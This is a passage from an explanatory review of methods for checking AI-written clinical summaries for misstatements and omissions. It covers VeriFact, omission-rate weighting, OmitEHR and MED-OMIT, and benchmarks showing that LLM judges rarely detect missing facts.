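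In the final paper, which appeared in the journal *NEJM AI*, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' standard on 93.2% of statements, while the highest agreement among the clinicians themselves was 88.5%, according to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*. It would be wrong to conclude that VeriFact is more accurate than a clinician. The first figure compares VeriFact with a majority verdict, and the second compares individual clinicians, each of whom makes mistakes. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, and each clinician independently gives the right one with probability p. Two clinicians then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

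p² + (1 − p)² = 0.885, so p ≈ 0.94

By this rough estimate, a typical clinician would match a perfect standard about 94% of the time, which is no worse than VeriFact.

Percentage agreement also makes the clinicians look more consistent than they were, because the chart supported most of what Llama wrote. In the 2025 preprint (an early public version of the paper), on average only 34% of pairs of clinicians agreed about atomic claims from Llama's summaries that at least one clinician had marked "not supported". When one of three people disagrees with the other two, one pair in three agrees, so the clinicians can rarely have been unanimous that a claim was unsupported. The standard is therefore least certain for the claims that a checker has to find.

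VeriFact also tended to return "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed". For the bile duct patient, it marked a history of heart muscle disease as "not supported" and explained that the chart didn't mention one. For the summaries by doctors, who knew things that the notes did not contain, merging the two verdicts raised agreement by 10 to 15 percentage points, to about 79%. VeriFact is therefore a poor tool for counting misstatements and hallucinations separately.

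VeriFact's performance depended most on how much text it retrieved. With a basic search, chance-corrected agreement on sentences from Llama's summaries was 0.50 when VeriFact retrieved five facts, 0.71 with ten, 0.85 with 25 and 0.90 with 50. Chung and colleagues lacked the hardware to test more than 50, and thought that agreement might still rise. If the search fails to return a cancelled order, the model cannot use it when checking the summary.

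### Where the verdicts go wrong

Splitting a summary into atomic claims can create errors that the summary does not contain. One of Llama's summaries listed several tests and said that together they showed no sign of heart or lung disease, infected heart valves or orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye. From this, VeriFact extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no orbital cellulitis, which makes no sense. Checking whole sentences also causes problems, because one verdict has to cover several claims. Almost 20% of the sentences in the doctors' summaries could not be true or false, mostly because they were incomplete or vague, compared with 0.4% of the atomic claims Llama produced from the same text. Yet in the preprint, VeriFact matched the clinicians' standard more often on whole sentences from Llama's summaries (92.7%) than on atomic claims (88.8%), possibly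 because 50 retrieved sentences contain far more information than 50 atomic facts.

How a program splits claims also changes the score. It could divide the invented potassium claim into "A potassium sample was taken at 06:00", which is true, and "Potassium was 5.6", which is false. Claim precision would then be 3/6, or 50%. If it instead divided the gentamicin claim into "Gentamicin was given" and "The dose was at 23:10", both would be false and precision would be 2/6, or 33%. The summary is the same in both cases, so scores from studies that split text differently are not comparable.

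Software can compare the numbers in a summary with those in the record, but it has to allow for rounding. One menstrual-health record gave a resting heart rate of 65.19 and 7.97 hours of sleep, and GPT-4o wrote "65 beats per minute" and "nearly 8 hours". A program that required identical digits would flag both. One that allowed a 10% difference would accept them, but would also accept a potassium of 5.6 instead of 5.9. The right tolerance depends on the measurement, so a clinician needs to set it. The program also has to account for units. The invented patient's creatinine of 164 µmol/L is about 1.9 mg/dL, the unit American hospitals use. A program that compares only digits would reject "1.9 mg/dL", which is correct, and accept "164 mg/dL", which is impossible.

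Fixed rules can do some of this checking. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that uses no language model. It splits the summary and the record into short statements and applies separate tests for numbers, negation and time. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, its precision was 0.89 and its recall 0.82. As with the older pipelines, an engineer can trace a mistake to its cause. But a checker with good overall figures can still fail completely on one kind of error, as happened with context errors in the basketball results.

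Trends and times are harder to check. To verify "Creatinine is rising", a program has to choose at least two results to compare. The menstrual-health study avoided this problem because its records already contained fields such as "HRV trend: stable", so the entailment model never had to derive a trend from readings. VeriFact had dates, but Chung and colleagues found that it made no real difference whether Llama received the retrieved facts in date order with times or ranked by relevance. They concluded that the model was insensitive to time. This is a serious weakness for patient data. "The latest potassium was 4.8" matches a result in the invented patient's record, and only the times show that the claim is false.

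Charts also contain contradictions. VeriFact treats everything in the chart as true, including mistakes that a later note has corrected. If one note records a penicillin allergy and a later one explains that the patient never had it, the first note supports a claim about the allergy and the second contradicts it. It is often better to trust the later note, but a model that takes little account of time can't do this reliably. Staff often make the problem worse by pasting old notes into new ones, which can give an outdated statement a recent date.

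### Can the model's own confidence replace checking?

The probabilities that a language model assigns to each token as it writes measure how predictable the wording is. After "Gentamicin was", the word "given" is likely in almost any hospital record, whether or not this patient received the drug. A low average probability might still identify summaries that need checking, with much less work than the methods above, but a summary can have a high average and misstate what happened to the patient.

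*Confidence Is Not Probability* (2026) tested the idea on 2,000 summaries that four open models wrote from hospital records. It reports AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen problematic summary as riskier than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Token probabilities reached 0.583, slightly worse than BERTScore at 0.607. A score that combined 26 features, including entailment, numerical accuracy and coverage of the source, reached 0.846.

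That last result used labels from another language model, Codex-GPT-5, which labeled 93.4% of the summaries problematic. Two physicians reviewed 200 of the summaries and judged 59.5% of them problematic. Against the physicians' labels, the combined score fell to 0.695. Checking the claims is still clearly better than relying on the model's confidence, but the score would rank a sound summary as riskier than a problematic one about three times in ten.

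## How can one measure what a summary leaves out?

Checking the summary alone cannot reveal a missing fact, so evaluators have to start from the source. The source may hold thousands of facts that the summary rightly leaves out, so someone has to decide which facts belonged in the summary before counting the missing ones.

That decision takes medical knowledge and an understanding of what the reader needs. Reiter (2026), in *Dont ignore omissions!*, suspects that this difficulty puts researchers off. In a quick search of the papers from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, 96 mentioned "hallucination" and none mentioned "omission". Yet omissions can be the more dangerous error. Reiter cites an evaluation by Wu and colleagues of language models' recommendations for 100 real medical cases. In 23% of the cases the models gave responses that could cause serious harm, and 76%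 of these were omissions. The evaluation covered recommendations rather than summaries, but doctors have the same difficulty noticing what is missing from either.

### The omission rate

The basic measure is a simple fraction:

omission rate = important facts absent from the text / important facts in the source

The record of the invented night contains eight facts, and the summary leaves out the temperature, the enoxaparin and the penicillin allergy. If all eight facts are important, the omission rate is 3/8, or 38%. The potassium, the desaturation and the gentamicin don't count as omissions, because the summary mentions them, though incorrectly, and those errors already lower its claim precision. A low omission rate is therefore no evidence that the facts in the summary are right, so it needs to appear next to a measure of misstatements.

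Asgari and colleagues divided by the total number of sentences in the transcripts, so their 3.45% cannot be compared with the 38% here, which has a different denominator. Event recall, which Shukla and colleagues calculated for monitoring data, is closer to the measure used here, because the omission rate is one minus event recall if the events are the important facts.

Counting facts equally puts a severe allergy on a level with a change in oxygen flow. Weights can correct this:

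weighted omission rate = weight of the absent facts / weight of all the facts

Suppose the doctor who takes over in the morning gives a weight of 3 to the allergy, the potassium and the cancelled gentamicin, 2 to the temperature, the creatinine and the desaturation, 1 to the oxygen flow and 0 to the enoxaparin. The weights add up to 16. The facts missing from the summary have weights of 3, 2 and 0, so the weighted omission rate is 5/16, or 31%.

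The zero is debatable. The doctor may regard enoxaparin as a routine preventive dose that anyone can find on the drug chart. A pharmacist who knows that the creatinine is rising might give it a 3. Now suppose that another summary of the same night omits only the potassium and the allergy:

| Weights | Omits temperature, enoxaparin and allergy | Omits potassium and allergy |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 3/8 = 38% | 2/8 = 25% |
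| The doctor's | 5/16 = 31% | 6/16 = 38% |
| The pharmacist's | 8/19 = 42% | 6/19 = 32% |

The summary that omits the potassium scores higher than the other with equal weights or the pharmacist's weights, but lower with the doctor's. A developer who chose the weights after seeing the summaries could make either one score higher. Evaluators should therefore fix the weights in advance and publish them.

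They can also report each level of importance separately, so they don't have to decide how many omitted changes in oxygen flow are as serious as one omitted allergy. By the doctor's weights, the original summary omits one of the three most important facts and one of the three at the next level. The other summary omits two of the three most important facts and nothing else. Both omit the allergy, and a hospital could reasonably reject any summary that does so, whatever its rate.

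Weights can be based on what several people include in their summaries instead of on one person's opinion. Reiter points to an early example, the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004. Several people summarise the same source, and the weight of a fact is the number of summaries that contain it. If four nurses summarised the invented night, and all four mentioned the allergy but only one mentioned the oxygen flow, the allergy would have a weight of 4 and the oxygen flow a weight of 1. However, the method requires several human-written summaries for every patient in the test.

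Clinicians agree fairly well about which facts a summary leaves out. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians labeled important content missing from summaries. Their labels matched with an F1 of 0.85 for hospital notes and 0.72 for consultations, where 1 would mean identical labels.

### Looking for a fact in the summary

An omission detector has to judge each fact's salience (how much it deserves a place in the summary) and its coverage (whether the summary conveys it). Of the ways to judge coverage, using embeddings takes the least computation. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes one such detector, EmbedKDECheck (Oukelmoun and colleagues, 2025). It converts the source and the summary to embeddings and uses kernel density estimation to find parts of the source that the summary does not cover.

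If the embeddings are pictured as points on a map, kernel density estimation places a small hill over every point that comes from the summary and adds up the heights of the hills. In its simplest form, the height at a point x from the source is

density(x) = (1/n) × [K(x − s₁) + K(x − s₂) + … + K(x − sₙ)]

where s₁ to sₙ are the summary's points and K is the shape of one hill, highest at its centre. If the density at a source sentence is close to zero, nothing in the summary resembles that sentence, and it may be an omission.

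This method takes few resources, but similar wording doesn't reliably show that the summary covers a fact. "Potassium was 5.9 at 06:00" is close to "Potassium was 4.8 in the first sample", so a summary with only the earlier result might appear to cover the dangerous one. The method also doesn't measure importance. A note that the patient ate breakfast could be as far from the summary as the note about anaphylaxis, and the software would flag both.

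A language model can compare the source's facts with the summary more carefully, especially if it first lists those facts and then gives a verdict on each, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found. Measuring salience, or how important each fact is, is harder. Researchers have tried to estimate it from written rules, a fact's effect on diagnosis, and what clinicians included in the past.

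### Fixed clinical rules

Rules suit structured data because a program can look up each fact by name. A hospital might give a weight of 3 to any potassium above 5.5 and any severe allergy, 2 to any temperature above 38 °C, and 0 to routine preventive drugs. The rules need almost no computing power and always give the same fact the same weight. A clinician who disagrees with a weight can find the rule and change it.

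Health services already use rules of this kind for documents that staff write. In Britain, a national standard for discharge summaries divides their contents into mandatory, required and optional components, according to *The Discharge Dilemma*. *A Closed-Loop Audit of Electronic Discharge Summary Completeness and Safety Netting* scored 100 surgical discharge summaries from a military hospital in Jordan against a twelve-item checklist, with one point per item. The average score was 5.8. Weighting every item equally makes the score easy to calculate, but it means that omitting the final diagnosis lowers the score no more than omitting a physical assessment.

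A rule for detecting omissions also has to check the source before the summary. One item on the Jordanian checklist is pending histopathology, meaning tissue samples that the laboratory has not yet reported on. If a patient had no such sample, a summary that doesn't mention one has omitted nothing. A program can distinguish this case from a real omission by checking the laboratory's records, which isn't possible with a checklist applied only to the summary.

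The main objection is that rules cover only what their authors foresaw. BT-45, for example, gave sensor artefacts a low score and so omitted the equipment fault in the episode that Reiter and colleagues examined. The enoxaparin example is similar, because a routine dose deserves attention only when creatinine is rising. An engineer can add a rule for that pair, but 50 kinds of fact form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, too many to write a rule for each.

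Thresholds can also miss rapid changes. With a limit of 5.5, a potassium of 5.4 would not be flagged, even if it had been 3.9 six hours earlier. Still, a short list of known dangerous combinations would catch many of the worst cases, and a hospital can add to it whenever a clinician reports one that is missing.

### The effect on a simulated diagnosis

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much each fact matters to the individual patient's diagnosis, whereas a rule gives a fact the same weight for every patient who meets its conditions. The researchers, from the company Curai Health, tested the method on notes that language models wrote from patient-doctor conversations. They used only the section that records the patient's account, which doctors rely on when considering possible diagnoses.

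GPT-4 does every step. It extracts a list of facts from the conversation and identifies those missing from the note. It also uses the conversation, not the note, to write a differential diagnosis, a list of up to ten conditions that might explain the patient's problem. It then sorts the facts by their importance to the differential diagnosis. The penalty for an omitted fact is 1 if it is critical, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise.

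These categories could undervalue a fact that points to an unlikely disease, so the method adds a score for uniqueness. For each diagnosis, GPT-4 groups the supporting facts that suggest the same underlying process, and does the same for the facts against it. A fact in a group S scores 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of facts in the group. If fever, chills and a headache all suggest inflammation, each scores 1/3, because a doctor could still suspect inflammation if the note left one out. If having eaten iceberg lettuce is the only evidence for a listeria infection, it scores 1. Each omitted fact costs the highest of its scores, and the total for the note is

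score = Σ max(i, u₁, …, uₖ)

where the sum covers all omitted facts, i is a fact's importance penalty and u₁ to uₖ are its uniqueness scores.

One of the published examples is a 49-year-old woman with heart failure who has been tired and dizzy for months. GPT-4's note omits five facts:

| Omitted fact | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Her haemoglobin is low | 1 |
| Her heart function is slightly reduced | 0.5 |
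| She is not short of breath and can lie flat at night | 0.1 |
| She travelled to Vermont to explore the mountains | 0.1 |
| She ate two cheeseburgers on the way | 0.1 |

The total is 1.8, more than half of it for the low haemoglobin, which was the reason for the appointment. That is a clear improvement on a count of five omissions. Two of the other penalties are doubtful. The note says that she has congestive heart failure, so it hardly omits her reduced heart function. The note also leaves out that she isn't breathless when lying flat, and the penalty for this is only as large as the one for leaving out the cheeseburgers. A doctor would want to know this because her legs have been swelling and such breathlessness is a classic sign that heart failure is getting worse.

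Three doctors checked the method on 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with GPT-4 on 80% of its decisions about whether a fact was missing. In 35 cases, about half of the disagreements, GPT-4 called a fact missing and the doctor called it partly included. They agreed with 89.3% of GPT-4's importance ratings, but they saw each rating first and changed it only if they disagreed, which probably inflated the figure. When all three rated another 51 facts, their importance ratings matched exactly on 78%, with kappas of 0.62 to 0.68 for pairs of doctors.

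Weighting made no difference to the ranking of the eight language models in the study. GPT-4 omitted the fewest facts, averaging 3.7 per note with a total penalty of 2.4, and the much weaker Llama 2 omitted the most, averaging 9.8 with a penalty of 6.5. The average penalty per omitted fact was between 0.62 and 0.66 for every model. A simple count may therefore be enough to rank systems that differ a lot, while weights matter more for judging an individual summary. Overlap scores were no help with either task for the best notes, since the rank correlation between a version of ROUGE-L and the total penalty was only 0.003 among GPT-4's notes.

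The most serious weakness is that a fact can be vital to treatment without affecting the diagnosis. GPT-4's instructions define a critical fact as one without which the list of diagnoses would change greatly. The invented patient's penicillin allergy neither supports nor refutes any explanation of the fever, so the penalty for omitting it would probably be 0.1. A summary that left out the allergy would then score better than one that left out a second, less important symptom. One could extend the method by also asking which facts would change the treatment plan, but Schumacher and colleagues did not test this.

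The weights also depend on which diseases GPT-4 lists. The trip to Vermont might matter if the list included Lyme disease, which ticks spread. If GPT-4 leaves a disease off the list, the facts that point to it get less weight, and the omission score falls in the cases where a doctor would most need those facts.

### Learning from past summaries

Hospitals have large archives of summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. OmitEHR, from Stanford, learns from these summaries what clinicians thought worth including. Asking a language model to judge salience instead is expensive for a long record, and its judgments may not match doctors' opinions. *MedPAIR* (2025) compared the relevance judgments of language models and physician trainees on 1,300 medical questions, and found that models performed better when they saw only the sentences that the trainees had marked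 as highly relevant.

OmitEHR's sources are the notes from a hospital stay, not raw measurements, and its target is the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that tells the story of the stay. First, a trained model ranks every sentence in the notes by the probability that a clinician would include its content. Then a language model checks the top K sentences against the generated summary and labels each as absent (0), indirectly related (1) or directly included (2). The candidate omissions are the top sentences with a label of 0:

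O(B) = TopK(S; salience) ∩ {s in S : coverage(s, B) = 0}

Here S is the set of source sentences, B is the generated summary and K is 100.

Lin and colleagues used 5,000 admissions with 2.9 million sentences, and kept 750 admissions for testing. GPT-5-mini compared every sentence with the summary that a clinician had written for the same patient. It labelled 5.9% directly included, 30.5% indirectly related and 63.5% not related. Lin and colleagues counted the first two groups as salient. Labelling all the sentences cost $678, far less than paying clinicians would have.

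The labels are only moderately reliable. Two clinicians labelled 300 of the same sentences. The kappa between the clinicians was 0.65, but the kappa between GPT-5-mini and each clinician was only 0.45 and 0.41. A third annotator reviewed the disputed sentences. In the 58 cases where the clinicians gave the same label and GPT-5-mini gave a different one, the annotator chose GPT-5-mini's label 26 times, so many of these sentences are probably borderline.

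This uncertainty affects the comparison with a language model that estimates salience directly. On GPT-5-mini's labels, OmitEHR ranked sentences slightly better than GPT-5-mini did without access to the clinician's summary, with an AUROC of 0.828 against 0.806. On the 300 sentences with clinicians' labels, GPT-5-mini scored higher, with 0.857 against 0.820, but the difference was not statistically significant. OmitEHR scored higher when only directly included sentences counted as salient, with 0.846 against 0.691. That difference was not statistically significant either, but OmitEHR had a statistically significant lead on a second measure, which gives more weight to finding the rare salient sentences.

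OmitEHR's advantage in cost is clearer. Checking a summary took under 20 seconds and cost $0.03 with GPT-5-mini or $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the same language model score every sentence in the record cost about six times as much. The gap grows with the length of the stay, because OmitEHR never sends more than 100 sentences to the language model.

### The blinded review

To find out whether the candidates were real omissions, Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write summaries of 25 admissions. For each summary, two board-certified clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from OmitEHR and another ten from a pipeline that used GPT-5-mini to judge salience. The clinicians did not know which system had produced which list.

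| | OmitEHR | LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| At least one clinician confirmed | 141 (5.6 per summary) | 83 (3.3 per summary) |
| Both clinicians confirmed | 71 (2.8 per summary) | 17 (0.7 per summary) |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR's lead is more convincing because it is larger under the stricter standard. The lead came from candidates further down the list, where OmitEHR continued to find real omissions. At least one clinician confirmed 48% of OmitEHR's first-ranked candidates, compared with 52% of the other pipeline's.

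Most of OmitEHR's false alarms came from misjudging which facts were important. At least one clinician rejected 179 of its candidate omissions. Clinicians judged 146 of these unimportant and 66 already covered by the summary, with some rejected for both reasons. Better coverage checks would therefore remove only some of the false alarms.

The clinicians saw at most ten candidates per summary and did not search the notes for others, so nobody knows how many important facts OmitEHR missed, and the figure of 5.6 is not an omission rate. The software removed identical sentences, but because the figure counts sentences rather than facts, two differently worded notes about the same fever could still count as two omissions.

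The coverage labels cannot supply the omission rate either. Gemini labeled 624 of the 2,500 top-ranked sentences as entirely absent from the summaries, which would suggest an omission rate of 25%. But both clinicians rejected 109 of the 250 candidates they saw, even though these 250 were the ones OmitEHR ranked highest.

The review has other limits. Neither clinician had treated the patients, and each candidate came with a short explanation written by a language model, which may have made the candidate seem more important. Lin and colleagues also included no candidate sentences known to be of low importance, so it is impossible to tell how readily the clinicians would have confirmed any sentence they were shown.

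### When clinicians leave things out

A system that learns from past summaries can also learn their faults. Occasional omissions do little harm: if nine clinicians in ten mention a fever, the model learns that a fever very likely belongs in a summary, and it will flag the tenth clinician's summary for leaving it out. Omissions that most clinicians share are much worse. None of the 100 discharge summaries in the Jordanian audit mentioned pending histopathology or told patients when to seek help, and only 27 reported significant test results. A model trained on them would learn to rank all three kinds of information near the bottom, and an evaluation against the same archive would give it a better score for that ranking.

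Summaries written by clinicians elsewhere have similar gaps. In *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents*, family physicians rated the plan for further investigations as insufficient in 18 of 65 summaries of their own patients' stays. These physicians had to act on the summaries, so their ratings are a better guide to what a summary should include than the residents' choices when writing them. A hospital could train a model on such ratings, but it would have far fewer ratings than old summaries.

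The format of the archive can also bias a model. Discharge summaries usually list allergies under a separate heading, so the account of the hospital stay may not repeat them. A model trained only on that account could learn to give allergies little weight. This would do little harm when the model checks the same section, but it would be dangerous if a hospital used the model to check nursing handovers.

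Applying the method to measurements would require software that first turns the readings into candidate facts, such as "oxygen saturation was below 88% for 35 minutes", so that a model could learn which ones clinicians mention. Any event the software failed to detect would not be on the list of facts, so the omission rate would not count it.

For the three facts missing from the invented summary, the methods would probably give these weights:

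| Missing fact | Fixed rules | Simulated diagnosis | Past summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 38.6 °C | High | High, because it suggests infection | High, because clinicians usually report fevers |
| Anaphylaxis to penicillin | High | Low, because it suggests no diagnosis | Uncertain, because it may have its own heading |
| Enoxaparin while creatinine is rising | Low, unless a rule links them | Low | Probably low, because the dose is routine |

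The allergy is a good reason to combine methods. A rule can require summaries to include severe allergies and dangerous laboratory results, and a model trained on past summaries can rank the many facts that no rule mentions. All three methods could still miss the enoxaparin, so their agreement would not prove that a summary is complete. To estimate how much a detector misses, clinicians have to read some whole records without its help. Repeating the review of 25 admissions this way would mean reading about 14,500 sentences, at about 580 per admission.

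## Can a language model be trusted as the checker?

An LLM judge takes a source, a summary and instructions, and returns a verdict, a score or a list of errors. It can assess almost anything a person can describe in words, including whether a summary leaves out something important. But the judge is also a language model and can be wrong, so someone has to check its output too.

### Setting up and testing a judge

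The usual test gives the judge and a group of clinicians the same summaries and rubric, and measures how well the judge agrees with the clinicians. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, used PDSQI-9, the nine-item scale for summaries of a patient's notes. They had physicians' ratings of 200 summaries and kept 40 of the summaries for the final test. They gave each judge the notes, the summary and the rubric, ran it seven times, and compared its median scores with the median scores of seven physicians.

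The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with five scored examples in its prompt, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818. Its Krippendorff's alpha was 0.677, just above the minimum for tentative conclusions. Both statistics cover every item on the scale, including how succinct and well organized a summary is, so they don't show that the judge found the same errors as the physicians. The judge took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary, while physicians took about ten minutes.

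Having several models discuss a summary made the results slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.768. In one case, the physicians' median score for organization was 3. Working alone, o3-mini flagged an event with the wrong time and also gave a 3. In the discussion, two copies of o3-mini praised the chronological order and agreed on a 5, which a third copy accepted.

Other teams give the judge a narrower task. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a set of judges for consultation notes, each of which applies a single criterion and has to extract quotations before giving its verdict. A person can then check the quotations instead of trusting the verdict. Judges do seem to work well on narrow tasks. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted AI answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories, and its agreement with physicians reached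 a kappa of 0.852.

A judge's agreement with doctors can also vary between criteria. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a judge with two eye doctors on answers to patients' questions. For accuracy, the judge's kappa was 0.79 with one doctor and 0.75 with the other, higher than the 0.66 between the doctors. For completeness, it was 0.44 and 0.47, compared with 0.57 between the doctors. A hospital that validated this judge on accuracy alone would overestimate how well it detects omissions.

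Judges may also favour text written by language models. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, GPT-4 scored its own draft replies to patients higher than clinicians' drafts. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 recognized its own style, but Gemini and Llama models preferred the same drafts, so that can't be the whole explanation. Croxford and colleagues, however, found no sign that the source of a summary affected a judge's agreement with physicians. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends testing judges for position and formatting biases, and reporting agreement corrected for chance.

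### Most of the flags were wrong

A judge's error count can be misleading, as Duke University's health system found when it tested Scout, which answers questions about a patient's record and summarizes it. Scout draws on laboratory values and vital signs as well as notes. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and a modified version of VeriFact to check 70 of Scout's outputs against the charts. The judge flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 misstatements.

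The researchers then checked every claim in five outputs by hand:

| Judge's verdict | Claims | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 170 | All 170 supported |
| Hallucination or misstatement | 17 | 11 supported, 6 not |

Sometimes the judge missed evidence that Scout had correctly cited. In other cases it rejected a correct paraphrase or flagged the omission of something irrelevant to the question. Two of the six remaining claims were also true, but Scout had not cited the right evidence for them. The other four were factual errors, so the error rate was 2% of 187 claims, not the 9% implied by the judge's verdicts. These errors included information that newer records contradicted.

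The five outputs contained a third of all the judge's flags, so they were probably not typical, and the proportion of false alarms may be different in the other 65. Still, the judge missed no unsupported claims in this small sample, which suggests that people could concentrate on checking the claims it flags. Its raw count should not be used as Scout's error rate, because it includes false alarms.

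### Notes that differ by one error

The Scout review did not measure omissions. To test whether judges can detect them, researchers need summaries known to lack a particular fact. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, from August 2026, introduced a benchmark of 500 pairs of consultation notes. The two notes in each pair are identical except for one planted error. The sources are transcripts of simulated consultations, not patient data.

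The clinicians' original notes had too many discrepancies to serve as the correct versions, so language models listed the facts in each transcript and used the list to repair the note. To create an omission, they deleted a fact from the repaired note. This was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed a check by other models, usually because the fact was still in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

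The researchers used 495 of the pairs for testing. In 293, the flawed note had lost a fact, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered one. They scored the judges in two ways. The easier test compares the judge's scores for the two notes in a pair:

paired score = (pairs where the flawed note scores lower + half of the ties) / all pairs

A judge that guesses scores 0.5 in this comparison. But a hospital has only one note for each consultation and no perfect version to compare it with, so a more realistic test measures how often a judge flags notes with an omission against how often it flags notes without one.

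Eight judge designs covered every combination of three choices. The judge checked either faithfulness alone or both faithfulness and completeness, gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and ran either once or eight times, with the eight answers averaged.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired score, added or altered facts | Paired score, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | False alarms |
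|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
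| Both | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight designs recognized added or altered facts well, with paired scores from 0.79 to 0.94, but their scores for omissions ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. Even the best design gave both notes the same score in 41% of the omission pairs and gave the flawed note a higher score in about 16%.

The results on single notes were worse. The design that flagged the largest share of notes with omissions flagged 42.3% of them, but also 32.1% of the notes without any. The scoring designs raised few false alarms only because they rarely flagged anything.

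Results on altered facts were also good on MEDEC, an independent collection of clinical texts that are either correct or contain one error, which physicians labelled. All the errors are substitutions, such as a wrong diagnosis, and there is no source to check the texts against. The best of the eight designs scored 0.83 on pairs from MEDEC and detected 51.3% of the flawed texts, with false alarms on 10% of the correct ones. However, a judge validated on MEDEC could be nearly useless for detecting omissions, because MEDEC has none.

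### Why better prompts did not help

Changing the prompt mostly changed how readily the judge flagged notes, whether or not they had omissions. Asking about completeness as well as faithfulness raised the paired score for omissions by 0.05 on average, as did asking for a score instead of a yes or no. Repeating the question eight times added 0.04. Repetition removes random variation between answers, but it can't help much if the judge overlooks the same missing fact every time.

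The researchers' own commercial judge had an instruction to ignore omissions. Deleting it did not help, but adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%. The false alarm rate stayed at 12.1%, above the 10% maximum that the researchers thought a hospital could tolerate.

They also tried GEPA, a program that tests a prompt on examples, has a language model rewrite it based on the mistakes, and keeps the versions that score better. In the main experiment, GEPA's winning prompt for the best judge raised the paired score on new consultations by only 0.004, far less than the score normally varies between runs.

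The likely explanation is that an omission leaves no text to examine. To answer "Is anything missing?", the judge must recall every important fact in the source and notice which one is missing from the generated text before giving a short answer.

### Checking one fact at a time

The researchers got better results by turning that one question into many small ones. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
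2. Another model removes weak or duplicated facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is in the note.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of those without. For omissions graded critical, it flagged 39.7%.

The last step greatly affects how many omissions are detected. Each note has about 38 facts, so one missing fact hardly changes the share of facts covered. On a smaller set of test notes, that share averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. Flagging notes whose share fell below a threshold detected 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging notes with any critical fact absent detected 20.6%, using the same verdicts and at the same false alarm rate.

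The other successful method used a single prompt from an early GEPA experiment, which told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. The judge originally had to answer without working through these steps. When the researchers let it reason at length first, it gave nearly all complete notes 10 out of 10. Flagging every note that scored below 10 caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes.

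Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes, 300 of which have an omission like those in the benchmark:

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions that it flags | 74 | 111 |
| Notes with omissions that it misses | 226 | 189 |
| False alarms | 19 | 43 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The single prompt finds more omissions at a tenth of the price, but it returns only a score, so a clinician has to search the note for the problem. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, so its results take far less time to check. Neither would be safe as the only check, because most of the flawed notes pass.

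Further experiments indicate that both the list and the separate verdicts help. On the smaller test set, a plain judge had a paired score of 0.57 for omissions. Adding the list of facts to its prompt raised the score to 0.63, and also letting it reason raised it to 0.70. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a verdict on each fact, reached 0.79.

Both methods did poorly when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, a finding might be missing from the account of the examination but still mentioned in the assessment. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. These omissions are usually less serious, but a doctor who reads only the section where the fact belongs will miss it.

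The pipeline was also poor at detecting added or altered facts, so a hospital that used it would need a separate judge for faithfulness.

### How far do these results apply?

Nearly all the results come from one family of GPT models, and the eight designs had to answer without extended reasoning. A Gemini model showed the same gap between omissions and other errors, but it was better at flagging single notes. With a plain prompt that asked for one score, it detected 19.9% of the notes with omissions at a false alarm rate of 2.1%. When the researchers flagged every note that scored below 10, it detected 44.9%, and the false alarm rate rose to 9.6%. They chose that threshold after seeing the scores, so it may not work as well elsewhere. Even so, a stronger model may be of some use without the elaborate pipeline.

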